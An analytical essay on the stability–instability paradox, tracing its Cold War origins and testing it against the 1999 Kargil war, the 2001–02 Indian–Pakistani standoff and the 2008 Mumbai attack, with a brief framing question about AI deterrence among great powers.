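# The stability–instability paradox in India–Pakistan crises and in AI deterrence between great powers

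## What the paradox claims, and the Cold War problem it came from

The stability–instability paradox is the claim that a stable nuclear balance between two states makes lower-level conflict between them more likely. Suppose two neighbours dispute a province, and each could destroy the other's cities even after absorbing a nuclear attack. One of them sends armed men across the border to take a few hills. The other could answer with nuclear weapons, but it would lose its own cities in return, which matter far more to it than the hills. The attacker knows this, so the threat of nuclear retaliation does little to prevent a small war even though it prevents a major one. Since the end of the Cold War, scholars have applied the idea mainly to India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a limited war a year later.

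A few terms recur throughout the debate. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, for instance because some of its missiles are on submarines at sea. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can protect its society by attacking first. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability. In its extreme form, mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could destroy the other as a functioning country. The nuclear threshold is the level of attack or loss at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally with its nuclear weapons.

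Strategic stability is harder to define. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports that most specialists take it to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis or to expand its arsenal. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), the political scientist S. Paul Kapur defines it more narrowly, as a low probability that a conventional war between two states escalates to nuclear use. He argues that the term had this meaning in the paradox from the start. He adds that the probability is a matter of leaders' beliefs, which can change. The narrower definition suits the paradox better, because the paradox concerns what a leader expects to happen after a limited attack.

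### From the hydrogen bomb to Snyder's essay

American strategists developed the idea of strategic stability in the 1950s out of a fear of surprise attack. Soviet bombers and missiles might destroy the US Strategic Air Command on the ground, so Washington planned to strike at the first sign that Moscow was preparing an attack. Moscow adopted a similar plan in the 1960s. The economist Thomas Schelling described the danger as each side's fear of "being a poor second for not going first". In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter questioned whether the balance was as steady as most critics and defenders of US policy supposed when, even after Sputnik, they assumed that a general thermonuclear war was very unlikely. The remedy was to give both sides weapons that could survive an attack, so that neither would need to rush to strike first.

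That remedy removed one way a nuclear war could start, but it did nothing to stop an army from invading an allied country. Wohlstetter himself made this complaint, with Stephen Prowse, near the end of the Cold War.

Other writers had noticed the gap much earlier. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that if the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it also increased "the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". That year the Eisenhower administration announced its doctrine of massive retaliation, which threatened a large nuclear response to lower-level aggression. According to Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, the doctrine was meant partly to warn Moscow against such local aggression. It failed as a declared policy because the Soviet Union could retaliate massively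 too. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, wrote in 1961 that if the United States relied on this threat alone, Soviet leaders probably felt they could attempt "a range of minor ventures" with impunity, even though some chance of retaliation remained.

Snyder's essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror" (1965) became the standard reference for the paradox. He called the nuclear relationship the balance of terror and the conventional one the balance of power. He reported a point often made by strategists, that the more stable the balance of terror becomes, "the lower the stability of the overall balance" in smaller conflicts. He wrote that if neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would be less inhibited about starting a conventional war than under an unstable nuclear balance. He said the same of limited nuclear use, which later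 definitions usually leave out.

An unstable nuclear balance can deter conventional war, as *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) explains with a formal model. If State A could destroy most of State B's nuclear weapons by striking first, it would be tempted to do so in a conventional war. B's leaders would therefore prefer to launch before they lost their weapons, and A's leaders, expecting this, would have even more reason to go first. Both governments understand that any conventional war between them will turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If both arsenals can survive a first strike, this reason for restraint disappears.

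Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that some other bargaining models give a different result, because a state with a nuclear advantage may become more aggressive. Snyder had also allowed for a contrary view. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, reread the 1965 text after years of citing it, and reported in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) that Snyder had followed his famous sentence with the remark that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Snyder did not use the phrase "stability–instability paradox". Krepon could not find out who coined it, though Robert Jervis was already applying it to Snyder's essay by 1988.

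### Waltz, Jervis and the problem of control

Two later theorists gave the idea its best-known short forms. Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons preserved peace among the states that held them, but he accepted that they also "tempt countries to fight small wars". He argued that countries can fight at low levels because they cannot fight at high ones. Jervis, in a 1984 book on US nuclear strategy, wrote that to the extent that the balance is stable against total nuclear war, "it will become less stable at lower levels of violence".

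Jervis nonetheless doubted that leaders could rely on keeping a small war small. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he starts by distinguishing two senses of winning a war. A country can come out better off than it went in or, in a weaker sense, better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but fighting made sense for them because they did better than they would have under Nazi victory. Neither side would win an all-out nuclear war in either sense.

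Jervis also noted that a conventional war takes a long time to do enormous damage, so either government can open negotiations before its losses become unbearable, though such attempts often fail, as they did in both world wars. Nuclear destruction could come within days or hours. A crisis could lead to a limited use of force, which could escalate by several routes to an all-out war that neither side wanted at the outset. Jervis called this possibility "significant, although impossible to quantify". On this view, mutual vulnerability does not make limited violence safe, because an attacker who starts a small war accepts some risk of total destruction. Jervis thought this risk explained why the superpowers had grown so cautious. When he wrote, they had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973.

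Jervis's own article contains evidence on the other side. Soviet and Chinese forces had skirmished on their common border although both countries had nuclear weapons, and in 1973 Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights. Some observers also blamed the nuclear stalemate for Soviet interventions in Africa. The fear of losing control evidently prevents some attacks but not others, and Jervis offered no way to predict which. His argument about control still has support, however. *Just Like Yesterday New Critiques of the Nuclear Revolution* (2023), a review essay, found that even recent books disputing how far nuclear weapons changed world politics support the idea that the risk of unintended escalation restrains mutually vulnerable states from war.

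### The problem in Europe

For Western governments, the paradox was first a practical worry about Germany and France. In April 1950, a US government paper estimated that Soviet forces could quickly take most of Western Europe. In 1955, NATO had fewer than 25 effective fighting divisions, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its western territory. Several scholars in the 1980s, including Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer, seriously questioned the size of the Soviet advantage, but analysts in the 1950s broadly agreed that it was substantial.

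The United States made up for this weakness by extending nuclear deterrence to its allies. That promise became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could do great damage to American cities. An American president might fight a nuclear war to save the United States, but he might not accept the destruction of American cities to save France. In that case, the stronger Soviet army could in principle win a conventional war in Europe without meeting a nuclear response. Nikita Khrushchev used this argument openly when he threatened Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

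Kapur describes how Washington responded by trying to make nuclear war more likely if the Soviet Union attacked. American ground troops in Europe served mainly as a tripwire, because an invasion would immediately draw them, and therefore the United States, into the fighting. The United States also placed tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near the battlefield, where an invading army would either attack them or provoke their use. In both cases, escalation could begin without a president calmly deciding on it.

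Other measures aimed to make a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons easier. Under limited nuclear options, the United States would strike only some Soviet targets, so that Moscow still had something to lose and a reason not to launch an all-out reply. Counterforce weapons, which aim at the enemy's nuclear forces, might reduce the damage of a Soviet reply and so might give Washington an incentive to strike first in a crisis, though many analysts doubted that counterforce would work this way. All these policies lowered strategic stability on purpose, but American strategists avoided saying so. Kroenig and Trager note that they preferred to speak of "coupling" a war in Europe to a global nuclear war.

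Strategists never agreed on how much of this was necessary. Kurita, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, describes three schools. The damage limitation school wanted to escape mutual vulnerability by combining counterforce strikes with missile defences. The military denial school accepted vulnerability but wanted the means to fight and win a limited nuclear war. The punitive retaliation school held that no special measures were needed, because even a slight risk of uncontrolled escalation would deter a Soviet invasion. It relied on much the same uncertainty that Jervis described.

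The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur takes this as a sign that the American measures worked, so he does not count Soviet restraint as evidence against the paradox. Kurita instead argues that if American strategic forces helped to deter an invasion despite mutual vulnerability, as people in the United States widely believed, then nuclear weapons restrain conventional war more than Snyder's reasoning allows. Moscow may also simply not have wanted to invade. The strategist Bernard Brodie found it hard to imagine a purpose that would justify the risk, and in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* he pointed to Soviet caution over Berlin and the hasty retreat from Cuba in 1962. John Mueller went further and argued that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the long peace, because modern conventional war was frightening enough without them.

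The European case cannot settle the matter, because all of these explanations predict no invasion. It is better evidence of what governments feared. The United States built forces and doctrines to counter the paradox, the Soviet Union interpreted some of them as preparations for a first strike, and the fear became one of the main causes of the arms race. Most of the violence between the blocs occurred outside Europe, in proxy wars.

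### The claim as a chain of three steps

Without the details of Cold War Europe, the paradox is a causal chain:

1. Neither state can win a nuclear war, because each has a second-strike capability, and both know it.
2. Both therefore expect that a limited fight between them is unlikely to escalate to nuclear use.
3. Attacks below the nuclear threshold therefore become more frequent or more serious than they would have been if leaders had feared escalation.

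Each step can fail separately. The second does not follow automatically from the first, since the leaders Jervis describes know that they cannot win and still fear losing control. The third step needs a revisionist state, one that wants to change existing borders, and that state must expect to gain from a limited fight. The Soviet Union was stronger than NATO on the ground, or seemed so, and could hope to gain. Pakistan is weaker than India, and Kapur argues that the danger of nuclear escalation protects it, which reverses the second step. The word "more" in the third step also needs a comparison. India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before either had nuclear weapons, so violence after 1998 proves little by itself.

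In South Asia, the questions are whether nuclear weapons made attacks more frequent or bolder, what each government believed about escalation when it attacked or held back, and whether both sides now tolerate a higher level of force. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, asks what the Cold War experience with nuclear weapons can teach about emerging technologies in general. For AI, the narrower question is whether regional rivals would feel freer to use AI-enabled coercion, cyber operations and proxies against each other if great powers came to deter one another from seeking decisive superiority in advanced AI.

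## Kargil, 1999: a limited war one year after the nuclear tests

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since both became independent from Britain in 1947. The territory had a Muslim majority, and its maharaja signed an agreement that year to join India. Indian governments have treated Kashmir as part of India ever since. Pakistan considers the accession illegal and points out that India never held the plebiscite Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru promised in 1947. Pakistan's founders wanted a homeland for the subcontinent's Muslims, and many Pakistanis therefore see their country as incomplete without Kashmir. Indian leaders see a Muslim-majority state inside India as evidence that the country is secular.

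Wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971 failed to settle the Kashmir dispute (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In 1971, India helped East Pakistan break away and become Bangladesh. The two governments agreed in 1972 on a Line of Control through Kashmir, which has served as the border there since. Kapur argues in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (2008) that the 1971 defeat taught Pakistan it could no longer confront India without risking catastrophe, and that it therefore stopped challenging India for Kashmir.

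The challenge resumed in the late 1980s. Kashmiris rebelled after decades of Indian misrule, including rigged elections and the arrest of elected officials. Pakistan trained and armed fighters and helped them across the Line of Control, though it had not created the grievances. In the same years it was acquiring the means to build nuclear weapons. By about 1990 both countries could probably have built them if needed, and several scholars count the two as a nuclear dyad from that year.

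India carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan answered with its own later that month. The United States and other countries imposed sanctions on both. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to the Pakistani city of Lahore to open a bus service between the two countries. He and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, signed the Lahore Declaration, which committed both governments to policies for preventing nuclear and conventional conflict. By then Pakistani reconnaissance parties had probably begun to cross the Line of Control.

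### The intrusion and the war

Near the town of Kargil, the Line of Control runs through mountains so high and cold that the Indian army left long gaps between its winter posts. The Kargil Review Committee, which the Indian government appointed in July 1999 to examine how the attack happened, partly reconstructed the Pakistani operation from captured diaries and intercepted messages. Pakistani officers crossed the line on reconnaissance in late January or early February and set up bases a short way inside Indian territory. Heavy snow delayed them in March, and most of the force probably entered in late April. Kapur dates the crossing to late 1998.

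The intruders were soldiers, many of them from the Pakistan Army's Northern Light Infantry, who posed as local militants. They moved through the gaps between Indian posts. Indian helicopters flew over them repeatedly, but most flights followed the valleys, and the men had time to hide when they heard the engines. They eventually held a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front.

Their positions overlooked the road that supplied Indian troops in northern Kashmir, including those on the Siachen Glacier. India had taken the glacier long after the 1972 agreement, and Pakistan's commanders hoped cutting the supply route would force India to leave. The committee believed the intruders planned to reveal themselves in the second half of May, before the main mountain pass opened and regular Indian patrols resumed. They would then hold the heights until foreign governments arranged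 a ceasefire that left them in place.

The plan failed early because shepherds who sometimes gathered information for an Indian brigade noticed the intruders on 3 May. Within a week the army had moved two battalions, already used to the altitude from service on Siachen, into one of the threatened sectors. Three more battalions followed, then two brigades by 24 May and another divisional headquarters by the end of the month. But Indian commanders were slow to grasp how many intruders they faced. Sumit Ganguly's *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008) reports that one brigade commander's estimate rose from about 100 men to as many as 800 by mid-May, and that the army raised it again before June.

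The Indian air force joined the fighting on 26 May. The government ordered the army and the air force to stay on the Indian side of the Line of Control, although a wider attack might have made it easier to dislodge the intruders. On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmed, told an interviewer that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Most observers took this as a veiled nuclear threat.

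The first Indian assaults went badly. Infantry climbed steep slopes in daylight towards the heights around Tololing, and a first attempt on Tiger Hill also failed. Pakistani soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles made air attacks difficult. The Indian army then relied more on artillery, and by early June it had recaptured 21 positions. In mid-June it took two heights that overlooked the Siachen supply route.

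Pakistan also came under diplomatic pressure. Some foreign governments had at first supported a ceasefire, but after the fall of Tololing they called on Pakistan to withdraw. In late June General Anthony Zinni, the head of US Central Command, bluntly told Sharif to end the operation. Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July looking for a way to save face, but President Bill Clinton insisted on an unconditional withdrawal. Sharif announced a pullback on 12 July but still maintained that the men on the heights were Kashmiri fighters acting on their own. The fighting ended within days. It had killed more than 1,000 soldiers, enough for political scientists to conventionally count it as a war, the first between India and Pakistan in 28 years.

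### Did nuclear weapons embolden Pakistan?

The committee thought that Pakistani leaders had reason to feel protected. For nine years they had supported an insurgency in which India suffered thousands of casualties, and India had never used its stronger conventional forces against them. The committee found Pakistan's support for the insurgency hard to explain unless Pakistan believed that its nuclear capability held India back. If Pakistan believed this, it could pursue both the proxy war and the Kargil operation "with impunity". The committee called Kargil a case of salami slicing, a Cold War term for taking pieces of territory too small for the other side to risk nuclear war over. In a passage that Krepon quotes, it wrote that conventional war remained possible up to some threshold after the tests and that Pakistan had exploited this margin.

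General Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, gave a speech on 12 April 1999 that fits this account closely. According to the committee, he said that the chance of a large conventional war with India was virtually zero, but that proxy wars were very likely. This was three weeks before India discovered his troops, so he was not speaking with hindsight. The speech shows that he thought a large war improbable, but not how much that belief influenced his and his colleagues' decision to send the soldiers.

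The committee's reasoning also has gaps, because it heard from Indian officials and had to infer what Pakistan's planners wanted. Successive Indian army chiefs told it that they had not seriously considered using their conventional superiority during the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to Pakistan's bomb. Their troops were busy in Punjab, the northeast and Kashmir, and had earlier been committed in Sri Lanka, while the government had cut the defence budget. If they were right, Pakistan was wrong to believe that its nuclear weapons had restrained India. That belief could still have emboldened Pakistan, and the committee thought Indian secrecy about nuclear matters had contributed to it.

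In a August 2004 interview, Benazir Bhutto, who had twice been prime minister, told Kapur that her government had seen Pakistan's nuclear capability as a deterrent to any future war. She said Pakistan could support a small insurgency in Kashmir because an Indian invasion "would have meant suicide". She also said that in 1989 and again in 1996 the army had shown her a plan much like the Kargil operation. Soldiers would climb the peaks and cut the supply lines to Siachen, and India could remove them only by conventional war. The generals were confident that Pakistan's nuclear capability would prevent such a war. Bhutto said she had rejected the plan because Pakistan lacked the political and diplomatic strength to turn a military success into a settlement.

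Jalil Jilani, who had been director-general for South Asia in Pakistan's foreign ministry, gave Kapur a similar explanation of the actual operation. He said that India would not have been restrained in its response if Pakistan had lacked a clear nuclear capability. In his account, the 1998 tests made Pakistani leaders more willing to challenge India because a major war had become unthinkable. He added that a fight between two declared nuclear powers would alarm other governments and draw them into the Kashmir dispute. Jilani's evidence has some weight because he admitted that Pakistani soldiers had begun the incursion, whereas Musharraf, by then president, told Kapur that local fighters had begun it and that the army had joined in only after India counterattacked.

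In *No paradox here?*, a statistical test of the paradox, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) object to Kapur's use of Bhutto's testimony. Bhutto was not in power during the Kargil war, so she could not report why the government of 1999 acted. They also argue that acknowledging a deterrent does not show that it made anyone bolder, since a government may be sure that its weapons will prevent an invasion and still not want to attack its neighbour.

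Both points are fair, but they don't discredit all of her evidence. Bhutto was prime minister from 1988 to 1990, when Pakistan was building up its support for the insurgency, so she knew that policy from experience. Her account of the generals' plan is also more specific than a general faith in deterrence, since it describes how the army expected to use nuclear protection to seize ground. But her testimony cannot show that this protection was enough to cause an attack. By her own account, the army had a similar plan in 1989 and 1996, when Pakistan already had a nuclear capability of some kind, and nothing happened because she refused as prime minister. By 2004 she also opposed Musharraf's government and had reason to present the army as reckless.

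The plan's history also makes it harder to judge how much the 1998 tests mattered. The committee reported Pakistani accounts that traced the idea to the 1980s, and claims that preparation for the operation began in 1997. If preparation began then, the committee reasoned, the tests were "not all that significant", because deterrence had existed since about 1990. Yet Musharraf disclosed that he had discussed the operation with political leaders in November 1998, soon after he became army chief and six months after the tests. Pakistan may have approved the operation partly because of the tests, even if the idea came earlier. Musharraf's appointment is an equally plausible reason for the timing, since he had served for years in the region and had taken part in an unsuccessful attack on Siachen.

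Other motives could have led Pakistan to attack even without nuclear weapons. Musharraf told Kapur that the Siachen glacier was "barren wasteland, but it belongs to us", and Jilani thought Kargil would not have happened without Siachen. Pakistani officers expected the heights to be prohibitively hard to retake. Kapur had pointed out in his earlier article that Pakistan could match India near the border, or even field a slightly larger force there for the first few weeks of a war, because India's troops were spread over a large country. Indian security forces were gaining the upper hand over the insurgents and international interest in Kashmir had started to fade, so a commander who wanted to revive the issue had reason to act soon.

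The hope of mediation is harder to classify. The committee noted that many of the forward positions held food for only two or three days, which made no military sense unless the planners expected a quick ceasefire. Intercepted conversations between Musharraf and his chief of general staff confirmed that they did. Pakistan had also hoped for outside help in earlier conflicts. But in its June 1998 resolution on the tests, the UN Security Council had named Kashmir as a root cause of tension, and the committee thought this might have encouraged Pakistan to believe that nuclear danger would lead the major powers to intervene on its side. To that extent, the hope of mediation came from the weapons and is not a wholly separate explanation.

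Ganguly, who disagrees with Kapur about much else, accepts that nuclear weapons played a part in the outbreak of the war. He and Devin Hagerty wrote that without them Pakistan "probably would not have undertaken the Kargil misadventure". This agreement is notable because it makes it harder for Ganguly's side to argue that nuclear weapons have made South Asia safer. It is still a judgement, since nobody can observe what Pakistan would have done without the bomb. The interviews and Musharraf's speech make it likely that nuclear weapons lowered the risk Pakistani planners saw in the operation, but they do not establish that the planners would have held back from it otherwise.

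Nuclear weapons did not protect Pakistan as much as it needed. Its leaders correctly expected that India would not launch an all-out war, but they wrongly assumed that India would therefore be unable to take back the mountains, and they misjudged whom foreign governments would blame. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (Tellis, Fair and Medby, 2001) lists the need to judge international reaction better among the lessons Pakistan drew, but adds that Kargil may not have been a complete failure from the Pakistani perspective.

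### Why India stayed behind the Line of Control

Ganguly finds India's restraint puzzling. The government felt betrayed so soon after Lahore, faced an election and an angry public, and had the forces to attack elsewhere along the border. Yet it confined the war to the Kargil region and kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Ganguly rejects the idea that leaders were trying to please world opinion after the tests, since a nationalist government with few scruples about using force was unlikely to put foreign approval first. He also doubts that American diplomacy explains how the war ended, because the fighting went on well after Washington tried to stop it. He concludes that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons was the main cause of India's restraint, but admits that he infers this without a decisive public statement from the people involved.

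Kapur asked Indian officials why their troops had not crossed the Line of Control, and most gave a reason other than Pakistan's nuclear weapons. V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, said that political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would best win it. Gopalaswami Parthasarathy, then India's ambassador in Pakistan, agreed. Malik added that the government would have let the army cross if the battle had gone badly. Pakistan's own attack had just shown that soldiers could cross the line without starting a nuclear war, and India could do the same. Vajpayee told Kapur that crossing had been unnecessary because India was winning, and that his government never thought Pakistan would use nuclear weapons even if Indian troops did cross.

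Former leaders have reasons to deny that an enemy frightened them. Kapur anticipates this objection and replies that they could have gained just as much by claiming that they had never considered crossing the Line of Control, which would have supported India's reputation for restraint. Malik admitted that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had led India to rule out a full-scale war. Kapur argues that Malik would probably also have admitted it if the weapons had kept India from crossing the Line. The argument has some force, though a general may find it less embarrassing to admit avoiding a nuclear catastrophe than to admit holding back from a limited attack.

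The sequence of events bears on what the Indians told Kapur. India imposed the limit while its first assaults were failing, and Malik dated its confidence in victory to early June. Success on the ground can therefore explain why the government kept the limit but not why it set it. Concern for world opinion or fear of escalation could explain both. The diplomatic outcome suggests that restraint had value, since governments that had first favoured a ceasefire came to demand that Pakistan withdraw. Tellis, Fair and Medby also found that India came to see international attention to Pakistani adventurism as potentially helpful, but India drew that lesson afterwards, so it does not prove what the cabinet was thinking in May.

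Bailo and Goldsmith use this disagreement as an example of how scholars read the same record in favour of the causal explanation they prefer, and conclude that the available evidence cannot settle it. That seems right about the Line of Control. But Ganguly and Malik both say that nuclear weapons made India unwilling to start a larger attack, so the remaining dispute is over how much force India thought it could use before it reached Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

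The war stayed limited, but Malik's account implies that India would have launched a larger attack if its infantry had kept failing. Kapur warns that Pakistan might have mistaken rapid Indian gains for a threat to its survival, especially if those gains endangered the command of its nuclear forces. The Indian leaders who dismissed this risk focused on what a sane opponent would choose to do and said less about what a frightened one might do if it misread an advance.

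### The 1965 war as a comparison

Pakistan had tried something similar before either country had nuclear weapons. In August 1965 it sent infiltrators into Indian Kashmir to start an uprising, then launched an army offensive in the Akhnur sector. The Kargil Review Committee recorded that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, had advised that India would not cross the international border in response. But India sent troops across it towards Lahore, and the war ended in a stalemate. Pakistan had also used disguised fighters in 1947, when a Pakistani general led a mixed force of soldiers, former soldiers and tribesmen into Kashmir.

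Both the method and the expectation that India would keep the fight local were old. Pakistani leaders had convinced themselves that India would do so in 1965, when they had no nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to attribute the same confidence in 1999 to the bomb. The committee saw a long Pakistani habit of misjudging India. Ganguly notes that nearly all the wars between the two countries had limited aims, and that commanders trained in the British tradition observed informal agreements against excessive force. This weakens his own case a little, since some of the caution he attributes to Pakistan's arsenal in 1999 might have come from older habits.

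Kapur would answer that 1965 is the wrong comparison, because the defeat of 1971 had since shown Pakistan how dangerous a war with India could be. Between 1972 and the late 1980s, Pakistan was weaker, had no bomb, and largely left Kashmir alone. It became active there again as it approached a nuclear capability. This timing fits his explanation, but it also fits three other changes he lists: Kashmiris had begun to rebel, the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan had shown how to support such a rebellion, and the end of the Cold War made Pakistan hope for more international interest. Pakistan then waited nearly a decade before Kargil.

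The two wars differ more clearly in how far India was willing to escalate. In 1965 it widened the war across the international border, but in 1999 it ruled out a full-scale war because of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, as Malik told Kapur in 2004. Malik believed a limited advance into Pakistani Kashmir had remained possible, but India recovered the heights without such an advance, so Kargil did not test whether he was right.

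## The 2001–02 standoff and Mumbai 2008: why India did not strike

Militants kept crossing from Pakistan into Indian Kashmir after Kargil, and in October 1999 a military coup brought Musharraf to power. On 1 October 2001 insurgents disguised as police drove a vehicle full of explosives into the gate of the state assembly in Indian Kashmir, and 26 people died. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Pakistan condemned the attack but refused India's request to ban the group.

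On 13 December gunmen drove up to the Indian parliament in New Delhi in the model of car that senior officials used. Parliament was in session, but an unarmed guard shut the doors of the main hall before the gunmen could enter. The attackers and several members of the security forces died in the gunfight. The Indian government concluded from telephone intercepts that the gunmen belonged to Jaish and to Lashkar-e-Taiba, another group based in Pakistan. It demanded that Pakistan ban both groups, hand over twenty people it accused of terrorism, and stop infiltration into Kashmir.

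### Operation Parakram

India also mobilised its army along the Line of Control and the international border in Operation Parakram. Kapur puts the Indian force at 500,000 troops, while Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, give nearly 800,000. Pakistan mobilised in response, and about a million soldiers soon faced each other. India planned to strike militant camps and seize territory in Pakistani Kashmir if Pakistan did not comply. In January 2002 it prepared a large commando raid across the Line of Control, then called it off.

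On 12 January Musharraf said on television that he would not let anyone use Pakistani territory for terrorism. He banned five militant organisations, including Jaish and Lashkar, and the authorities detained more than 800 militants the next day. He also said that no Pakistani could cut ties with Kashmir. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, visited both countries and told Indian leaders that Musharraf was working to reduce terrorism. India did not attack, but its army stayed at the border.

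The second peak began on 14 May, when militants attacked an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, near Jammu, and killed more than 30 people, mostly soldiers' wives and children. India then planned a much larger operation. Three strike corps, the army's main offensive formations, would advance from Rajasthan into the Thar Desert, destroy Pakistani forces and seize territory. Vajpayee visited the troops and called for a "decisive fight", and the navy moved five of its most advanced warships to the western fleet. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. The United States, Britain, Germany and Japan advised their citizens to leave the region.

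In early June the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, obtained a promise from Musharraf to end infiltration across the Line of Control "permanently". Armitage told the Indian government, which asked him to announce the promise publicly while he was in India. Tension eased within weeks. According to Krepon's *Terrorism in India*, the two armies began to demobilise after the state elections in Indian Kashmir that autumn, ten months after the crisis began. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, reports that the standoff cost India 65 billion rupees, about 1.5 billion dollars, and that India suffered 798 casualties, although it never invaded.

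### Why India did not attack in 2002

Indian leaders later said they had not needed to attack because the threat had worked. Vajpayee told Kapur that the United States had given a clear assurance that Pakistan would act against cross-border terrorism. Brajesh Mishra, his national security adviser, said the operation had achieved its goal of curbing terrorism. George Fernandes, the defence minister, said the army had stayed in place to show that another attack would bring an immediate response, and that none had followed.

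Fernandes's claim is hard to accept. The Kaluchak killings took place while the army was deployed, and India did not respond with force. Pakistan never handed over the twenty suspects. Leaders who had ordered such an expensive mobilisation had an obvious reason to call it a success. But Musharraf did make concessions, and these explain Indian restraint better in June than in January. Infiltration fell after his January speech, but Ganguly points out that snow reduces it every winter. Sood reports that infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 percent by late June, which snow cannot explain.

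Slow mobilisation helps explain India's restraint in January more than in May. India kept its offensive forces deep in the interior, and its reserve formations took more than a month to deploy. Pakistan's troops had less distance to cover and were ready first, so India lost the chance to raid and withdraw before Pakistan could respond. By May the Indian army was already at the border, so slow mobilisation cannot explain why India held back then, although its army still could not surprise the Pakistani troops opposite. Ganguly adds that India seems to have lacked mobile units with the weapons and night-vision equipment for quick raids on militant camps. He thinks this could explain why India launched no small strikes, but not why it decided against a larger war.

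The effect of American pressure is harder to isolate. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan and depended on Pakistani air bases and supply routes, and Pakistan kept reminding it that an Indian threat in the east drew Pakistani troops away from that war. Ganguly found little evidence that Indian leaders worried much about disrupting the American campaign, and he notes that the same government had tested nuclear weapons in defiance of world opinion. But Vajpayee's explanation for not striking depends on an American assurance. This suggests that Washington influenced India mainly by extracting promises from Musharraf and vouching for them, and that US pressure and diplomatic gain are therefore partly the same explanation.

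American involvement may also have made the crisis worse at first. Polly Nayak, a former US government specialist on the region, wrote that both countries treated the American presence as "insurance against escalation to war". A government that believes this can threaten more freely. But Rediff's *When India, Pak nearly went to war* (2006), a report on a study by Nayak and Krepon, says senior officials in Washington thought war possible "either by design or by inadvertence".

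Ganguly finds the other explanations incomplete and concludes that fear of nuclear escalation was the main cause of Indian restraint. Sultan (2014), in *South Asian Stability-Instability Paradox*, also writes that fear of nuclear retaliation deterred India from crossing the international border. Kapur thinks nuclear weapons did not play a major role in January. He accepts that they helped to end the second peak, as did India's wish to avoid high casualties and American anger, but he considers India's belief that coercion had succeeded the most important reason.

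Mishra's testimony supports both sides. He told Kapur that India held back in June because the pressure was working. But in a later remark that Sood quotes, he said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border. He doubted that Pakistan would use them, but thought that crossing the Line of Control or the Punjab border was "bound" to lead to all-out war. He had told Kapur, however, that during the Kargil war Pakistan's nuclear weapons would not have stopped the cabinet from letting the army cross the line.

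Statements made during the crisis are no better as evidence. An analysis reported by UPI (2004) found that India played down the nuclear danger at both peaks because it did not want to support Pakistan's description of Kashmir as a "nuclear flashpoint". Indian officials began to stress nuclear deterrence after mid-June 2002, when the worst had passed.

The war plans are more useful, since officers drew them up to be carried out, not to impress anyone. A retired vice-chief of the Indian army told Kapur that India could have cut Pakistan in two with conventional forces, but that Pakistan would then have used nuclear weapons. The planners therefore chose to draw Pakistani forces into battle and inflict damage that would take Pakistan a long time to repair. Pakistan's arsenal limited the size of the war India prepared for, but India still prepared for a large one. The plans don't explain why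 Vajpayee never gave the order. By June he had several reasons not to attack, any two of which might have been enough: Musharraf had made a public pledge, India could not expect to surprise Pakistan, the American government was asking him to wait, and he had some fear of nuclear escalation.

### The attack on Mumbai

India and Pakistan agreed on a ceasefire along the Line of Control in November 2003 and then held private talks about Kashmir. Mishra thought the standoff had made this possible. In an interview quoted in Stolar's *To The Brink*, he said that "a more rational view prevailed" once the two countries had gone to the brink. Pakistan's foreign minister at the time later claimed that the two governments had come close to signing a comprehensive agreement.

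On 26 November 2008, ten men who had come by boat attacked several places in Mumbai, including the Taj hotel. They carried satellite phones, GPS handsets and high-resolution satellite photographs of their targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Attacks in Mumbai, India, and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2008). Their handlers followed the television coverage from a house in Karachi and directed them by phone. India's elite commandos arrived about ten hours after the first shots, and it took three days to end the attack. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) counts 164 dead and more than 300 wounded. Sood, as well as Yusuf and Zeb, gives 174 dead, including 26 foreigners. The higher total probably includes the nine attackers who died.

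Lashkar-e-Taiba's responsibility for the Mumbai attack is well established. Indian police captured one attacker, Ajmal Kasab, alive, and India had recordings of the attackers talking with their handlers. In May 2009, Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency acknowledged in a report to India that the "defunct" Lashkar had mounted the attack from inside Pakistan.

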